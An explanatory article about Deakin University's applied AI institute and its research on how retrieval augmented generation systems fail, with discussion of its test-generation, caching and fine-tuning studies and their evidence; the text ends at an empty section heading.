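# Deakin University's A2I2 and the seven failure points of retrieval augmented generation

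## The institute and its work on reliable AI software

The Applied Artificial Intelligence Institute, usually written A2I2 and pronounced "A squared, I squared", is a research group at Deakin University in Victoria, Australia. Some of its staff do basic research in machine learning. Others practise AI engineering, the software engineering of products that contain AI models. This includes designing and testing the products and keeping them working once people rely on them.

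The engineers' best-known paper, *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* by Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), lists seven ways a system that answers questions from a collection of documents can fail, and draws on three such systems the authors built. It is probably well known mainly because of its timing. More and more software engineers were adding this kind of search to their products, and the authors could present their study as the first to investigate it from a software engineering perspective.

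These systems use retrieval augmented generation (RAG), which gives a language model relevant text along with each question. A language model, such as GPT-4, is an AI model that produces text in response to text. On its own, it answers from its training data, which leaves out a company's internal files and anything written after that data was collected. It also sometimes produces a hallucination, a statement that looks right but is false. To build a RAG system, developers take a corpus, the collection of documents from which answers should come, and split it into chunks, which the system stores and retrieves as units. A second model computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages about similar things get similar lists. The system also computes an embedding for the question, finds the chunks with the closest embeddings, and passes them to the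 language model. These chunks form the context, from which the model should draw its answer. For example, the model can tell an employee how much parental leave the firm gives, even if its training data didn't cover this, as long as the context includes the right page of the staff handbook.

### Origins, people and clients

Deakin University launched A2I2 in April 2019 with A$32.7 million and almost 100 staff by merging two existing groups. The Centre for Pattern Recognition and Data Analysis (PRaDA), under Svetha Venkatesh, worked on machine learning. The Deakin Software and Technology Innovation Laboratory (DSTIL), under Kon Mouzakis, built software. Mouzakis had arrived three years earlier, after 26 years at Swinburne University of Technology, and had brought an entire team with him, according to *Alfred Deakin Professor Kon Mouzakis*, a profile on Deakin's website. Venkatesh and Mouzakis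 still co-direct the institute.

The merger brought together professional software developers and people who design learning algorithms. The seven failure points paper came largely from the developers. Two of its five authors, Stefanus Kurniawan and Zach Brannelly, appear on Deakin University's current staff list as software engineers.

In April 2025 the University Council changed "Institute" in the name to "Initiative". Deakin University's *A2I2 Deakin's first research initiative* (2025) explains that the Council keeps this title for a small number of university-wide research groupings. The work stayed the same. The official short form is now Deakin Applied AI, though the web address and some job titles still use the old abbreviation.

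Rajesh Vasa heads translational research and development, which turns research into working systems for outside clients. Scott Barnett, the paper's lead author, is one of its three deputy heads and leads the generative AI team, which advises organisations on where to use generative models and designs the systems for them. Mohamed Abdelrazek, a co-author, is professor of software engineering. Before his doctorate in cloud computing security, he managed more than 40 people at a large software house, according to Deakin University's *Professor Mohamed Abdelrazek*.

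The team spends much of its time on client work. Barnett led 24 translational projects in five years, according to Deakin University's *Associate Professor Scott Barnett*. Some of them are closely related to the subject of the 2024 paper. Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, paid for work on answer extraction that began in December 2023, a month before the paper appeared, and Harley-Davidson later paid A$213,000 for work on a natural-language interface to user manuals.

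The largest contract Deakin University lists in Barnett's funding is worth A$1 million and runs from July 2025 to July 2027. The client is Red Velvet AI, which makes AI products for education. At their joint laboratory, the AI Bakery, Red Velvet AI tests and refines its products before selling them more widely, and Deakin's researchers study AI systems in use. Barnett said at the launch that AI realises its potential "through validation in context" (Deakin University, 2025), a view also found throughout the 2024 paper.

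In 2025 Barnett's team won A$499,667 for a second project from Australia's Economic Accelerator, a federal scheme for commercialising university research. The money was to build Overseer, a platform that would trace manufacturing defects to their causes. The project has since stopped, but it led to ForgeX.ai, which Deakin University's *AI solution for Australian composites manufacturers* (2026) describes as a set of apps that let manufacturers question their own data in ordinary language. It can run on a factory's own premises, and workers with minimal training in machine learning can operate it. Luke Preston, who runs the industry research centre that contributed A$110,143, expects efficiency gains of 30 to 50 per cent for manufacturers that have no data system now. His figure is a funder's forecast rather than a measured result.

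### What the institute says about safe AI

Deakin University's current overview of the institute lists "AI Safety and assurance" as one of 13 research themes. *Our research* describes the theme only as finding efficient ways for machine learning to proceed "with minimal human supervision", with drug design and chemical reactions as examples. This describes learning from little labelled data, so it may be under the wrong heading. Model safety, alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) appear instead as interests within the generative AI theme. The institute's website names these subjects but does not set out a responsible-AI programme for them.

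The directors have said more about their general aims, and have emphasized human oversight from the start. At the 2019 launch, the university promised research into how AI systems can present information to build trust. Mouzakis describes keeping people "in the loop" as a main goal of the research, and predicts that AI will change how people make decisions but that "the human will always remain in control". Venkatesh's stated goal is dependable AI that serves society and stays in line with people's needs and values. These statements of intent do not cover who checks a system before it goes to a client, or against what standard.

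Venkatesh's side of the institute has also done technical work on safety. Venkatesh and Sunil Gupta, who heads the institute's optimisation research, led a project on the hidden weaknesses of machine learning models, funded by the Australian Research Council. Deakin University's *Unlocking trust in AI* (2025) lists methods for correcting biased predictions, detecting whether someone has tampered with a model, and neutralising "Trojan" triggers, patterns an attacker plants in a neural network to make it misbehave on cue. The team released code along with the methods. This machine learning research was separate from the work of Barnett's engineers.

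Deakin University's *AI Principle*, a university-wide policy, commits Deakin to being open about the limitations and biases of the technologies it designs, and to complying with privacy and copyright law. The policy presumably applies to the institute, but it gives no specific guidance on how the institute should build or test its systems.

Barnett's stated aim is to create robust AI systems and to "mitigate the unique failures of AI systems", which is narrower than any of this and easier to assess. In practice, that has meant asking what ordinary software developers can do when one component of their product is a model they did not build and cannot inspect. The group was working on that question well before language models became popular.

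### AI services that change without notice

By the late 2010s, a developer who wanted an application to recognise objects in photographs could pay to use an online service from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The application sends an image over the internet and gets back labels, such as "dog", each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Most developers expected such a service to behave like other software, giving the same output for the same input until the vendor announced a new version.

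*Losing Confidence in Quality* (Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues, 2019) reports an 11-month study of three vendors' image-labelling services in 2018 and 2019. The researchers repeatedly sent the same three sets of images, the largest with 5,000, to each service. The three services agreed on the top label for fewer than 5 per cent of the images in any set, so a developer could not swap one vendor for another. One service also changed its own top label over time, for about 16 per cent of the images in one set and 6 per cent in another, and the vendors gave developers no clear notice of such changes. The researchers judged the labels stable on the whole but not constant, and advised against using the services where safety was at stake. They also sent one service a single white pixel, and it returned labels including "microwave oven" and "sky", with confidence scores from 51 to 95 per cent.

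The following year, Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence in *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!*. They illustrate the danger with a fictional developer who builds a fall detector for an aged-care home. The detector uses a rented service to watch for a "person" who goes from vertical to horizontal. Months later the service begins to label some residents "child", and staff have to check far too many cases by hand. The developer tested everything carefully and does not know why this is happening.

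Their remedy is a proxy server, a program that sits between the application and the rented service. The developer first gives it a benchmark set of images typical of the application, each with its correct label. The developer also sets tolerances, such as how many labels an image may gain or lose, how far a confidence score may move, and which labels must always appear. The proxy sends the benchmark to the service and records the results. It then gives the application a token, a code that represents the service's behaviour at that moment, and the application attaches the token to every later request. The proxy sends the benchmark again on a schedule, perhaps once a day. If the results have moved beyond the tolerances, the old token becomes invalid and the next request returns an error code with the reason, so programmers can handle an otherwise silent change like any other software error.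 The developer can choose a warning or a log entry instead.

To test this, the authors examined one widely used service's responses to 6,680 images, collected every eight days from November 2018 to March 2019. The first and last responses differed for 331 images, about 5 per cent. The top label for a picture of a sheep changed from "sheep" in November to "mammal" in March. A street scene lost labels including "car" and "road" and gained "building" and "house". The service returned a success code for the sheep picture when an application queried it directly, but the proxy returned an error.

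Across the 331 images, the proxy counted 2,461 labels added or dropped and 1,054 changes in confidence. The authors call these changes substantial, which overstates some of the confidence changes, since the tolerance was only 0.01 and the sheep's score had moved by less than 0.02. A larger limitation is that the experiment shows only that the proxy can detect kinds of changes the authors already knew were in the data. They had not yet tried it with developers or in a working product, and each check costs money because vendors charge for every image.

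Someone has to choose the numbers that determine the proxy's tolerances. The companion tool Threshy helps with a closely related choice, the confidence score above which an application accepts a label. No single threshold suits every application. In *Threshy*, Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020) show two spam filters that need thresholds of roughly 0.2 and 0.65 because their scores for legitimate email cluster in different places.

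The right threshold also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. The Threshy paper gives the example of a tomato-picking robot that passes each vine twice a week. Missing a ripe tomato does little harm because the robot returns in a few days, but an unripe tomato is lost once picked. The developer therefore runs labelled examples through the rented service, uploads a file with the true labels, predicted labels and confidence scores, and enters the cost of each kind of error, ideally with the farmer's help. Threshy counts the correct, false and missed detections at different thresholds, and an optimisation algorithm proposes a threshold for each label. The developer adjusts the proposal and downloads a configuration file that the application and any monitoring system can read, so the threshold can be changed later without changing the code. Threshy handles only classification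 (assigning labels), and it too had yet to be evaluated with practitioners.

The problem returned in a harder form with language models. Developers again rent a model that the vendor can replace, and Barnett and colleagues note that its performance characteristics "change with each new release". They cite both 2020 papers on this point and add that nobody had yet made whatever adaptations systems built on language models might need.

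The earlier tools do not transfer directly to RAG systems. The proxy needs a benchmark with known correct answers and an output that a program can compare with it. A program can easily detect that the label "fauna" has disappeared from a picture of an iguana, but it is much harder to detect that two differently worded paragraphs give the same answer, or that the second omits an important condition. The benchmark is also often missing, because clients who supply thousands of documents seldom include a list of questions with correct answers. The institute later tried to narrow this gap with a test generator called RAGProbe. Threshy relies on a confidence score for every prediction, and a generated paragraph usually has no comparable score. A RAG system also contains at least two models that can change, and if its builders replace the embedding model, they have to reprocess every chunk in the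 corpus.

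## The seven points at which retrieval augmented generation fails

Barnett and colleagues based the list on three systems, two that were in use at Deakin University and one that they set up as a test.

Cognitive Reviewer helps PhD students at Deakin with their literature reviews. A student enters a research question and uploads a set of papers. The system ranks the papers by how well they fit the question, and the student can then ask questions about the whole set. The developers never see the documents in advance, so they can't check that the text will be processed correctly.

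AI Tutor answers students' questions about a unit (Deakin's name for a single subject) using 38 items of teaching material. These include PDFs, web pages and videos, which the speech recognition model Whisper transcribes. Each answer lists its sources so that students can check it. The team built the tutor between August and November 2023 and began a pilot on 30 October in a unit with 200 students.

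The team used the remaining system to try a larger corpus. It drew on BioASQ, a public set of biomedical questions with reference answers. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how biomedical experts write both, basing the questions on what they need to know in their own work. Each question calls for a yes or no, a single fact, a list or a short summary. The Deakin team indexed open-access papers from the collection, put 1,000 questions to the system and had GPT-4 write the answers. A model judge, a language model that grades another system's answers, then marked them. The team inspected 40 issues by hand, along with every answer the judge had flagged as inaccurate, to look for patterns.

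### Preparing and searching the documents

An invented example shows where each failure arises. A student asks a system like AI Tutor, "What is the word limit for Assignment 2, and when is it due?" This year's assignment guide sets a limit of 2,000 words and a due date of 12 May. The corpus also contains last year's guide, which set a limit of 1,500 words.

Chunk size can cause problems. Large chunks can bring in irrelevant text, while no single small chunk may contain enough to answer some questions. If the heading "Assignment 2" falls at the end of one chunk and "2,000 words" at the start of the next, the second chunk no longer shows which assignment the word limit belongs to, and a search for Assignment 2 may miss it.

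Chunking can also remove an answer altogether. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) split passages into chunks of 80 tokens (words or parts of words) and discarded any leftover piece shorter than 20 tokens. This made 23 of 500 test questions unanswerable before any search took place. With chunks of 140 tokens, only 3 became unanswerable. None of the seven failure points quite describes this, though *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) has separate categories for chunking errors.

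The closest is **FP1, missing content**, which occurs when no document in the corpus answers the question. The system should reply "I don't know", but if the corpus covers related topics, the model may produce an answer anyway. In the example, suppose the lecturer announced the due date only in class, and the guide gives only the word limit. The system replies "2,000 words, due on 5 May". The word limit is right but the date is hallucinated, and the student has no way to tell which is which.

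Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested almost exactly this situation, using three-part questions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, made an unsupported claim on 71 per cent of the parts that the material didn't cover. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and point out any gaps reduced this to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, the figure fell from 90 to 6 per cent. So developers may be able to prevent much of FP1 with a better prompt. However, this was a pilot with only 30 cases, and the reference texts were short and tidy. A real search might return five loosely related chunks, which could make the gap harder for a model to recognise.

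Some systems have a language model rewrite a question before searching. Suppose the student asks only for the word limit and then types, "And when is it due?" The second message is useless as a search query on its own, so the rewriter uses the earlier conversation to turn it into "When is Assignment 2 due?" AI Tutor did this for requests such as "Explain this concept further." A bad rewrite, such as "When is Assignment 1 due?", would cause errors in every later step, but the list doesn't include it as a separate failure point.

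The search then needs a measure of how close the question's embedding is to each chunk's. Barnett and colleagues mention cosine similarity as a typical choice. For a question with embedding $q$ and a chunk with embedding $c$, it is

$$
\text{similarity}(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}
$$

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom treats the two lists as arrows in space and multiplies the arrows' lengths together. Dividing by this product means that only the arrows' directions affect the score. Two arrows pointing the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. With embeddings of just two numbers, a question at (3, 4) scores 24/25, or 0.96, with a chunk at (4, 3) and 0 with a chunk at (4, −3). Real embeddings are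 much longer, and Muthyam's had 384 numbers.

A high-scoring chunk is about something similar to the question but may not contain the answer. A forum thread where students worry about Assignment 2 might well score higher than the line in the guide that gives the limit.

The system keeps only the k chunks with the highest scores, a method known as top-k retrieval. **FP2, missed the top ranked documents**, occurs when the answer is in the corpus but its chunk ranks too low to be kept. In the example, the system returns five chunks and this year's guide ranks sixth, behind last year's guide and some forum threads. The model doesn't receive the current limit, so it may answer "1,500 words".

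Returning more chunks helps the search find the right passage but can make the answers worse. As Muthyam raised the number of chunks, k, from two to five, the share of questions for which the search found the right passage rose from 73 to 83 per cent. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer peaked at 48 per cent with three chunks, then fell to 37 per cent with five. Muthyam used a small, old answering model with a limit of 512 tokens, and the longer prompts came close to that limit. Current models can handle far more text, so the best k for them is probably higher.

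### From retrieved chunks to an answer

Some systems next use a reranker, a model that processes the question and each chunk together and reorders the chunks by relevance. A developer might retrieve 20 chunks by cosine similarity, rerank them and keep the best five. This could move the chunk in sixth place into the top five, though a poor reranker could also push a good chunk out.

A stage that Barnett and colleagues call the consolidator then fits the chunks into the prompt. Model vendors limit how much text a prompt can contain and how much a customer can send within a given time, so the consolidator has to drop or condense some of the text, or spread it over several prompts. **FP3, not in context**, occurs when the search finds the right chunk but the consolidator leaves it out of the prompt. In the example, this year's guide ranks fourth, but the three long chunks above it use up the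 space.

It is unclear how FP3 arose in the authors' own three systems. Their summary lists no reranker or consolidator among the stages of any of them, although they mention in the text that Cognitive Reviewer ranks uploaded papers.

**FP4, not extracted**, means that the model received the right answer but failed to give it. According to Barnett and colleagues, the usual cause is too much irrelevant or contradictory text. In the example, the model receives both guides and answers "1,500 words".

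Versions of the same document are especially likely to cause this trouble because their embeddings are so similar. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested plain RAG on 869 questions about software documentation that exists in many versions. For a question about version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library, the correct page ranked last of seven, behind pages for later versions. Multiple versions of a document can therefore cause FP2 as well as FP4.

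Across four language models, plain RAG answered 34 to 58 per cent of the questions correctly. The paper's own system, which records each chunk's version and the changes between versions, scored 84 to 94 per cent. Much of the improvement came simply from restricting the search to the right document and version, which raised plain RAG's score with one of the models from 40.5 to 85.5 per cent. For a tutor, the equivalent would be to label every chunk with its year and search only the current year's chunks.

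A better language model is not enough to solve the problem. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) took 83 medical questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly without any documents and gave it one outdated document for each. GPT-5.5 then got 74 of them wrong. This test is harsher than FP4, since the model had no current document to compare with the old one. It is closer to an FP2 failure in which retrieval leaves out this year's guide but includes last year's.

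Giving four open models the dates of the document and the question made only a modest difference. But when the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the two larger models switched to the current answer in at least 47 of 50 cases. Labelling last year's guide "applied until December" might therefore help more than giving its publication year.

The last three failures concern how the model presents what it has found, a step the paper assigns to a "reader":

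- **FP5, wrong format:** the student asks for a table with one column for the limit and one for the date, and gets a paragraph.
- **FP6, incorrect specificity:** the answer is too general or too specific for the person asking. "Assignments are usually 1,500 to 3,000 words and fall due late in the term" is true but doesn't help. In a teaching tool, a bare "2,000 words, 12 May" could also fall short, if the designers wanted students to learn how to plan an assignment of that length. Vague questions can cause this failure too.
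- **FP7, incomplete:** the system gives the word limit and leaves out the due date, although both were in the context. Barnett and colleagues suggest asking about each item separately.

### Telling the failures apart

In the example, FP2, FP3 and FP4 can all produce the same wrong answer, "1,500 words", so an engineer who sees only that answer can't know which stage to fix. The engineer might improve the reranker when the right chunk was already in the prompt, or rewrite the prompt when the chunk never got there, and neither change would help.

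The engineer therefore needs a record of what each stage passed on. In LlamaIndex's *RAG Failure Mode Checklist*, the company, which makes software for building RAG systems, advises developers to keep the question, the retrieved chunks, their similarity scores and the final prompt for every failed answer. The engineer can then find the chunk with this year's word limit by hand and trace how far it got:

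| In the index? | Among the five retrieved? | In the final prompt? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | FP1, or a loss during chunking |
| Yes | No | – | FP2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | FP3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | FP4 |

If the table points to FP4, the engineer can delete last year's guide from the prompt and run the model again. If the answer changes to 2,000 words, the old guide probably caused the error.

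Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of diagnosis in *RAGExplorer*. They used a set of questions about news articles that includes the exact sentences needed for each answer, so a program can check where those sentences went missing. For a wrong answer, the program first checks for FP1 and FP5. It then records FP2 if a broad range of highly ranked chunks contains less than 70 per cent of the needed sentences. If those chunks contain enough but the smaller set that reaches the model doesn't, it records FP3. If the model received every needed sentence, it records FP4. A language model sorts most of the remaining cases into FP6 and FP7, which depend on what the user wanted.

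This draws the line between FP2 and FP3 slightly differently from the original paper. If the broad range covered 20 chunks, the guide in sixth place would count as FP3, whereas Barnett and colleagues would call it FP2 because the search never returned it. Anyone comparing counts from different studies would first need to check which definition each one uses.

The categories can reveal problems that an overall score hides. An expert using RAGExplorer found that accuracy was almost the same whether or not chunks shared some text with their neighbours. But without the overlap, FP2 was less common and FP3 more common, meaning that the search found more of the evidence but ranked it too low for it to reach the model. This suggested adding a reranker, which would not have been clear from the accuracy figures alone. Another expert found that larger embedding and reranking models reduced accuracy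 from 59 to 55 per cent, with more cases of FP3 and FP4.

### How strong the evidence is

Barnett and colleagues don't report how often each failure occurred in any of their systems, so a developer can learn from the paper that retrieval and generation both go wrong, but not which deserves more attention. Their public archive, *Data for: Seven Failure Points* (2023), contains the 1,000 biomedical questions, scripts for rerunning the system and at least three examples of each failure. The archive's description doesn't give frequencies either.

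BioASQ would also be a poor guide to how common FP1 is. Its experts avoid questions that have no clear answer in the literature, and discard any they can't answer adequately from the articles they find. Content would presumably be missing mainly when the Deakin team hadn't downloaded the relevant article. Students and employees ask unanswerable questions much more freely.

The size of the biomedical test is also uncertain. The paper's introduction and conclusion refer to 15,000 documents, but its description of the test gives 4,017, and the authors don't explain the difference. Although the difference doesn't cast doubt on the individual failures, it matters because the test's stated purpose was to explore the problems at a larger scale.

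The model judge was more pessimistic than the human checkers, but none of the checkers was a biomedical expert, and the paper acknowledges that the model may have known more than they did. A checker without medical training might accept a fluent answer that the judge had rightly rejected. The choice of judge can also change the result. When Mohammadi replaced one model judge with a stronger one, an apparent difference in accuracy between the two models being tested disappeared.

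Outsiders can't check the evidence from the other two systems at all, because the authors withheld it as confidential. These are the systems with real users, and a developer would probably learn more from their failures than from those in a test built from a public dataset. The evidence from AI Tutor was also very early. CAIN's *Accepted Papers* (2024), a page from the AI engineering conference that accepted the study, gives a submission deadline of 20 November 2023, three weeks after the student pilot began. The authors promised to present further findings once the pilot ended.

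The main reply to these criticisms is that the paper describes itself as an experience report. It sets out to identify kinds of failure, and one clear example is enough to show that a kind exists. Measuring how often each kind occurs would be a different study, and the results would depend heavily on the corpus, the users and the model. The conference invited short papers on practitioners' experiences and on research in progress.

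This answers the complaint about missing counts well, though the paper gives grounds for that complaint by also describing the biomedical test as "an empirical experiment". It is less convincing on whether the list is complete. Three systems from one team can show that seven kinds of failure exist, but they can't rule out an eighth, and lost chunks and bad rewrites are plausible candidates.

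## The paper's lessons and the institute's later experiments

Barnett and colleagues draw two main conclusions from their three systems. First, developers can't validate a RAG system, or confirm that it does its job well enough, until it is in operation. Second, they have to build up its robustness by adjusting the system as problems appear, rather than designing it in at the start.

Both conclusions follow from how little the developers know in advance. Someone testing a payroll program can write down a few salaries and the correct tax on each. The builders of a RAG system usually have no such list and can't foresee how people will phrase their questions. With Cognitive Reviewer, the documents also arrive after release. A RAG system also has many settings, including the chunk size, the embedding model and the wording of several prompts, and the best combination depends on the documents and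 the questions.

The conclusion about validation is worded more strongly than the rest of the paper supports. The paper mentions generating test questions artificially as an alternative to a pilot, and its biomedical test put 1,000 questions to a system that had no users. It would be safer to say that good tests are hard to construct before release and will miss some of what users do.

### Nine practical lessons

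The paper also lists nine practical lessons. All of them draw at least partly on AI Tutor, which had only just reached students. The paper gives no figures for how much any of the changes helped.

Some of the lessons concern what to put in the prompt. AI Tutor gave more accurate answers with a context limit of 8,000 tokens than with 4,000, which the paper notes is contrary to earlier work with GPT-3.5. The effect may depend on the model. *RAGGED* (2025) tested many combinations of retrievers and answering models and found that more retrieved text helped some models but made others worse, whatever the retriever, reranker or prompt. Adding each chunk's file name and number also helped AI Tutor. The Deakin paper lists this as an improvement to retrieval, but the benefit it describes comes later, when the language model extracts the answer from the chunks.

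Free, open embedding models did as well as commercial ones on short texts. The authors advise developers to make every stage of the system easy to reconfigure, and to monitor and recalibrate the system constantly. They repeat that developers can test its performance only while it is running, because the automated grading methods they considered need questions with known answers.

Two more lessons rest largely on other people's research. Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, so developers should check whether users can bypass a fine-tuned model's restrictions. A system may adapt better to a new field if its developers train the retriever and the answering model together instead of assembling separate parts.

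The remaining lesson is to use a semantic cache to save money and time. The group went on to study caching, testing and fine-tuning in 2024. All three studies used models available by early 2024, so their failure rates are not a guide to current systems.

### Reusing old answers

A semantic cache stores past answers and reuses one when a new question seems to mean the same as an old one. For example, a system can answer both "When is Assignment 2 due?" and "What's the deadline for Assignment 2?" with one call to the language model. Caching also helps a system stay within the vendor's usage limits when a whole class asks questions at once. Barnett and colleagues suggest filling the cache with common questions in advance.

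The cache compares embeddings, so it can mix up similar questions just as a search can mix up similar chunks. A cache error may be worse, because the wrong answer goes straight to the student, whereas a language model that receives the wrong chunk might still detect that it doesn't answer the question.

In *LLMs for Test Input Generation for Semantic Caches*, Rasool, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe VaryGen, a tool they built to find such mistakes. It has a language model extract facts from a document and write a question that each fact answers. It then searches the corpus with each question, and discards the question if the search doesn't return the document it came from. Finally, a language model rewrites each remaining question in many ways that should all have the same answer. A good cache will match these rewordings with each other, but not with rewordings of a different question.

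The team started with 52 distinct questions that students might ask about their assignments, such as the word limit or whether they may use generative AI. With VaryGen's variations there were 2,266. The team put them one at a time into GPTCache, a popular open-source semantic cache, using three different sets of models to compare the questions:

| Models used | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Usable answer missed | Share of returned answers that were wrong |
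|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1,234 | 885 | 128 | 42% |
| SBERT | 1,422 | 360 | 446 | 20% |
| ONNX | 1,111 | 314 | 806 | 22% |

In the few remaining cases, the cache correctly returned nothing. One student question about the word limit for a report's background section got the answer for the aims section, and another about how to proceed with an assessment got advice on how to earn a high distinction.

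All three versions reused an answer only if the similarity score reached 0.9. A higher threshold would presumably have produced fewer wrong answers but more calls to the language model. The scores come from different models, so 0.9 may have been a stricter test in one version than in another. The group had faced the same problem with image labels, and built Threshy to deal with it.

The error rates are rough because the test questions contained errors. When people checked 100 of the variations, they judged that 20 didn't fit the original answer, so some of the cache's apparent mistakes and successes were probably errors in the test. Nearly every test question was also a rewording of an earlier one. Real students would ask more questions that the cache had never seen, and it could return a wrong answer to any of them.

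### Testing before release

In *RAGProbe*, Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues (2024) addressed the shortage of test questions for RAG systems as a whole. Their tool generates questions and expected answers from a corpus, puts the questions to a RAG system and uses a model to mark the replies.

RAGProbe works from "evaluation scenarios", each of which covers a particular kind of question and specifies how to choose documents, how to split them, which chunks to use, how to prompt the model that writes the question and what counts as a pass. For a question with a numerical answer, for example, RAGProbe picks ten documents at random, splits them into chunks of 3,000 characters and takes one chunk containing a number from each document. GPT-4 then writes a question and its answer from that chunk, such as the total attendance at the 1982 World Series (384,570).

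Three of the six scenarios come from the seven failure points paper. Two of these combine several questions in one, with answers either in a single document or in several, and so test for incomplete answers (FP7). The third asks something the corpus doesn't cover (FP1), and the system passes only if it says it doesn't know. The other three scenarios, for numbers, dates and multiple-choice questions, come from other research.

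The team generated 180 questions, 30 for each scenario, from scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and other web pages. They tested each of five open-source RAG systems on all 180 questions, using the systems' default settings.

| Kind of question | Failure rate across the five systems |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 29% |
| Date or time | 40% |
| Number | 45% |
| No answer in the corpus | 65% |
| Several questions, one document | 78% |
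| Several questions, several documents | 91% |

The authors advise developers to give priority to combined questions. But the marking explains much of the difference in failure rates, since a reply that got two parts right and missed the third counted as a failure. If a combined question has three parts and each fails 40 per cent of the time, as the date questions did, all three will succeed only 0.6³, or 22 per cent, of the time. That gives a failure rate of 78 per cent, the same as for combined questions about one document, so those questions may have been no harder on average than their parts.

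One system, Quivr, clearly did have a problem with combined questions. It failed on all of them, compared with 17 per cent of the number questions and 20 per cent of the date questions.

The 91 per cent rate suggests that drawing on several documents causes some extra difficulty. However, these questions could be very strange. The paper's example combines three: where the 1924 Winter Olympics took place, who produced "track 3 of the album" and who was the first member of the 50 home run club. Few users would ask these together, and a system has no way to identify the album.

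The results for questions without an answer are easier to act on. Danswer failed all 30 because it answered from the language model's general knowledge, while Quivr failed only 17 per cent of them. A developer who wanted answers only from the company's own documents could have found this problem before any user did.

Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues also compared RAGProbe with RAGAS, an existing tool that generates test questions. On the scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and web pages, the five systems failed 37, 37 and 42 per cent of RAGAS's questions, and 60, 53 and 62 per cent of RAGProbe's. In the version for the 2025 CAIN conference, they changed the last figure to 64 per cent (Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). The paper was a candidate for a distinguished paper award at the conference.

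The three scenarios from the failure points paper account for all of the extra failures. Their average failure rate was 78 per cent, while RAGProbe's number, date and multiple-choice questions averaged 38 per cent, about the same as RAGAS's questions. This is good evidence that the list of failure points can help testers find weaknesses, but weaker evidence that RAGProbe is the better tool, because someone could presumably write similar combined questions for RAGAS.

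In the 2024 version, the authors used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the difference could be due to chance. They compared the two tools' failure rates and got a p-value of 0.25 for the three datasets and 0.0625 for the five RAG systems. Both are above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and they concluded that the differences might be random.

In fact, the test could not have given any other verdict. It looks at whether the differences between pairs of figures mostly go the same way, giving more weight to the larger ones. If the tools were equally good at exposing failures, each difference would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With $n$ pairs, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

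$$
p_{\min}=2\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}
$$

The smallest p-value the test can give is 0.25 for three pairs and 0.0625 for five. RAGProbe had the higher failure rate in every pair, so the result was as favourable as it could be. A p-value below 0.05 would have required at least six pairs. Comparing the hundreds of individual answers would have been much more informative, as long as the analysis accounted for all five systems answering the same questions.

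RAGProbe weakens the claim that developers can validate a RAG system only in operation. It can produce a test before the system has users, and developers can run it automatically each time they change the code. Other researchers have also found serious weaknesses this way. Percin and colleagues (2025) ran more than a thousand experiments and found that commonly used retrievers can become much less accurate after minor changes to a question's wording.

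But a test like this can't measure how often real users will run into a failure, because that depends on what they ask. It also can't locate the fault, because RAGProbe has access only to the final answer. The RAGProbe paper recommends a better embedding model for systems that get numbers and dates wrong. That would help if the search had missed the right chunk (FP2), but not if the language model had received the chunk and failed to use it (FP4).

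### Fine-tuning the answering model

Barnett and colleagues had presented fine-tuning as the main alternative to RAG, with some drawbacks. The company's data becomes part of the model, which makes it hard to control who can see what, and developers have to retrain the model when the data changes. Developers can also combine the two methods by giving the retrieved chunks to a fine-tuned model. In *Fine-Tuning or Fine-Failing?* (2024), Barnett, Brannelly and colleagues tested whether this improves the answers, first on questions from Telstra's customers and then on public data.

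The team fine-tuned two open models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, on 200, 500 or 1,000 question-answer pairs. These came from BioASQ, from Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, and from Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. The models then answered new questions using five retrieved chunks. A model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and the team averaged the scores over ten rounds.

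Fine-tuning almost always made the answers worse in this experiment, although OpenAI's guidance at the time was that 50 to 100 examples typically brought clear improvements. After fine-tuning on 200 examples, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 4.38 to 3.14 and its completeness from 4.55 to 2.35. The one tie was Mixtral with 500 examples from the Google searches, which scored 4.87 for accuracy with or without fine-tuning. More examples didn't reliably help. On Qasper, Mixtral's accuracy was 4.04 with 500 examples and 3.28 with 1,000.

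The authors acknowledge that their training sets were small, that they tried few training settings and that a model judge may be less reliable than people. They also say that the prompts and retrieval methods varied, which is a serious limitation because a fair comparison would change only the answering model. The study provides little evidence about OpenAI's advice on its own models, because the team used GPT-4 only for comparison and did not fine-tune it.

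The paper also has some inconsistencies. It calls one of the models both "Mistral" and "Mixtral", which are two different models from the same company. It also reports that Mixtral lost more than a point of accuracy on Qasper after training on 500 examples. Its final score was 4.04, so it would have had to start above 5, the top of the scale.

Another possibility is that the models learned to give shorter answers. Some reference answers in BioASQ and Qasper are just yes or no, and a judge looking for completeness might mark down such a reply even when it is right. The authors don't report answer lengths, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from the models getting worse at using the chunks. Even so, the results give teams good reason to compare a fine-tuned model with the original on their own documents before adopting it.

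### The AI Tutor pilot and later work

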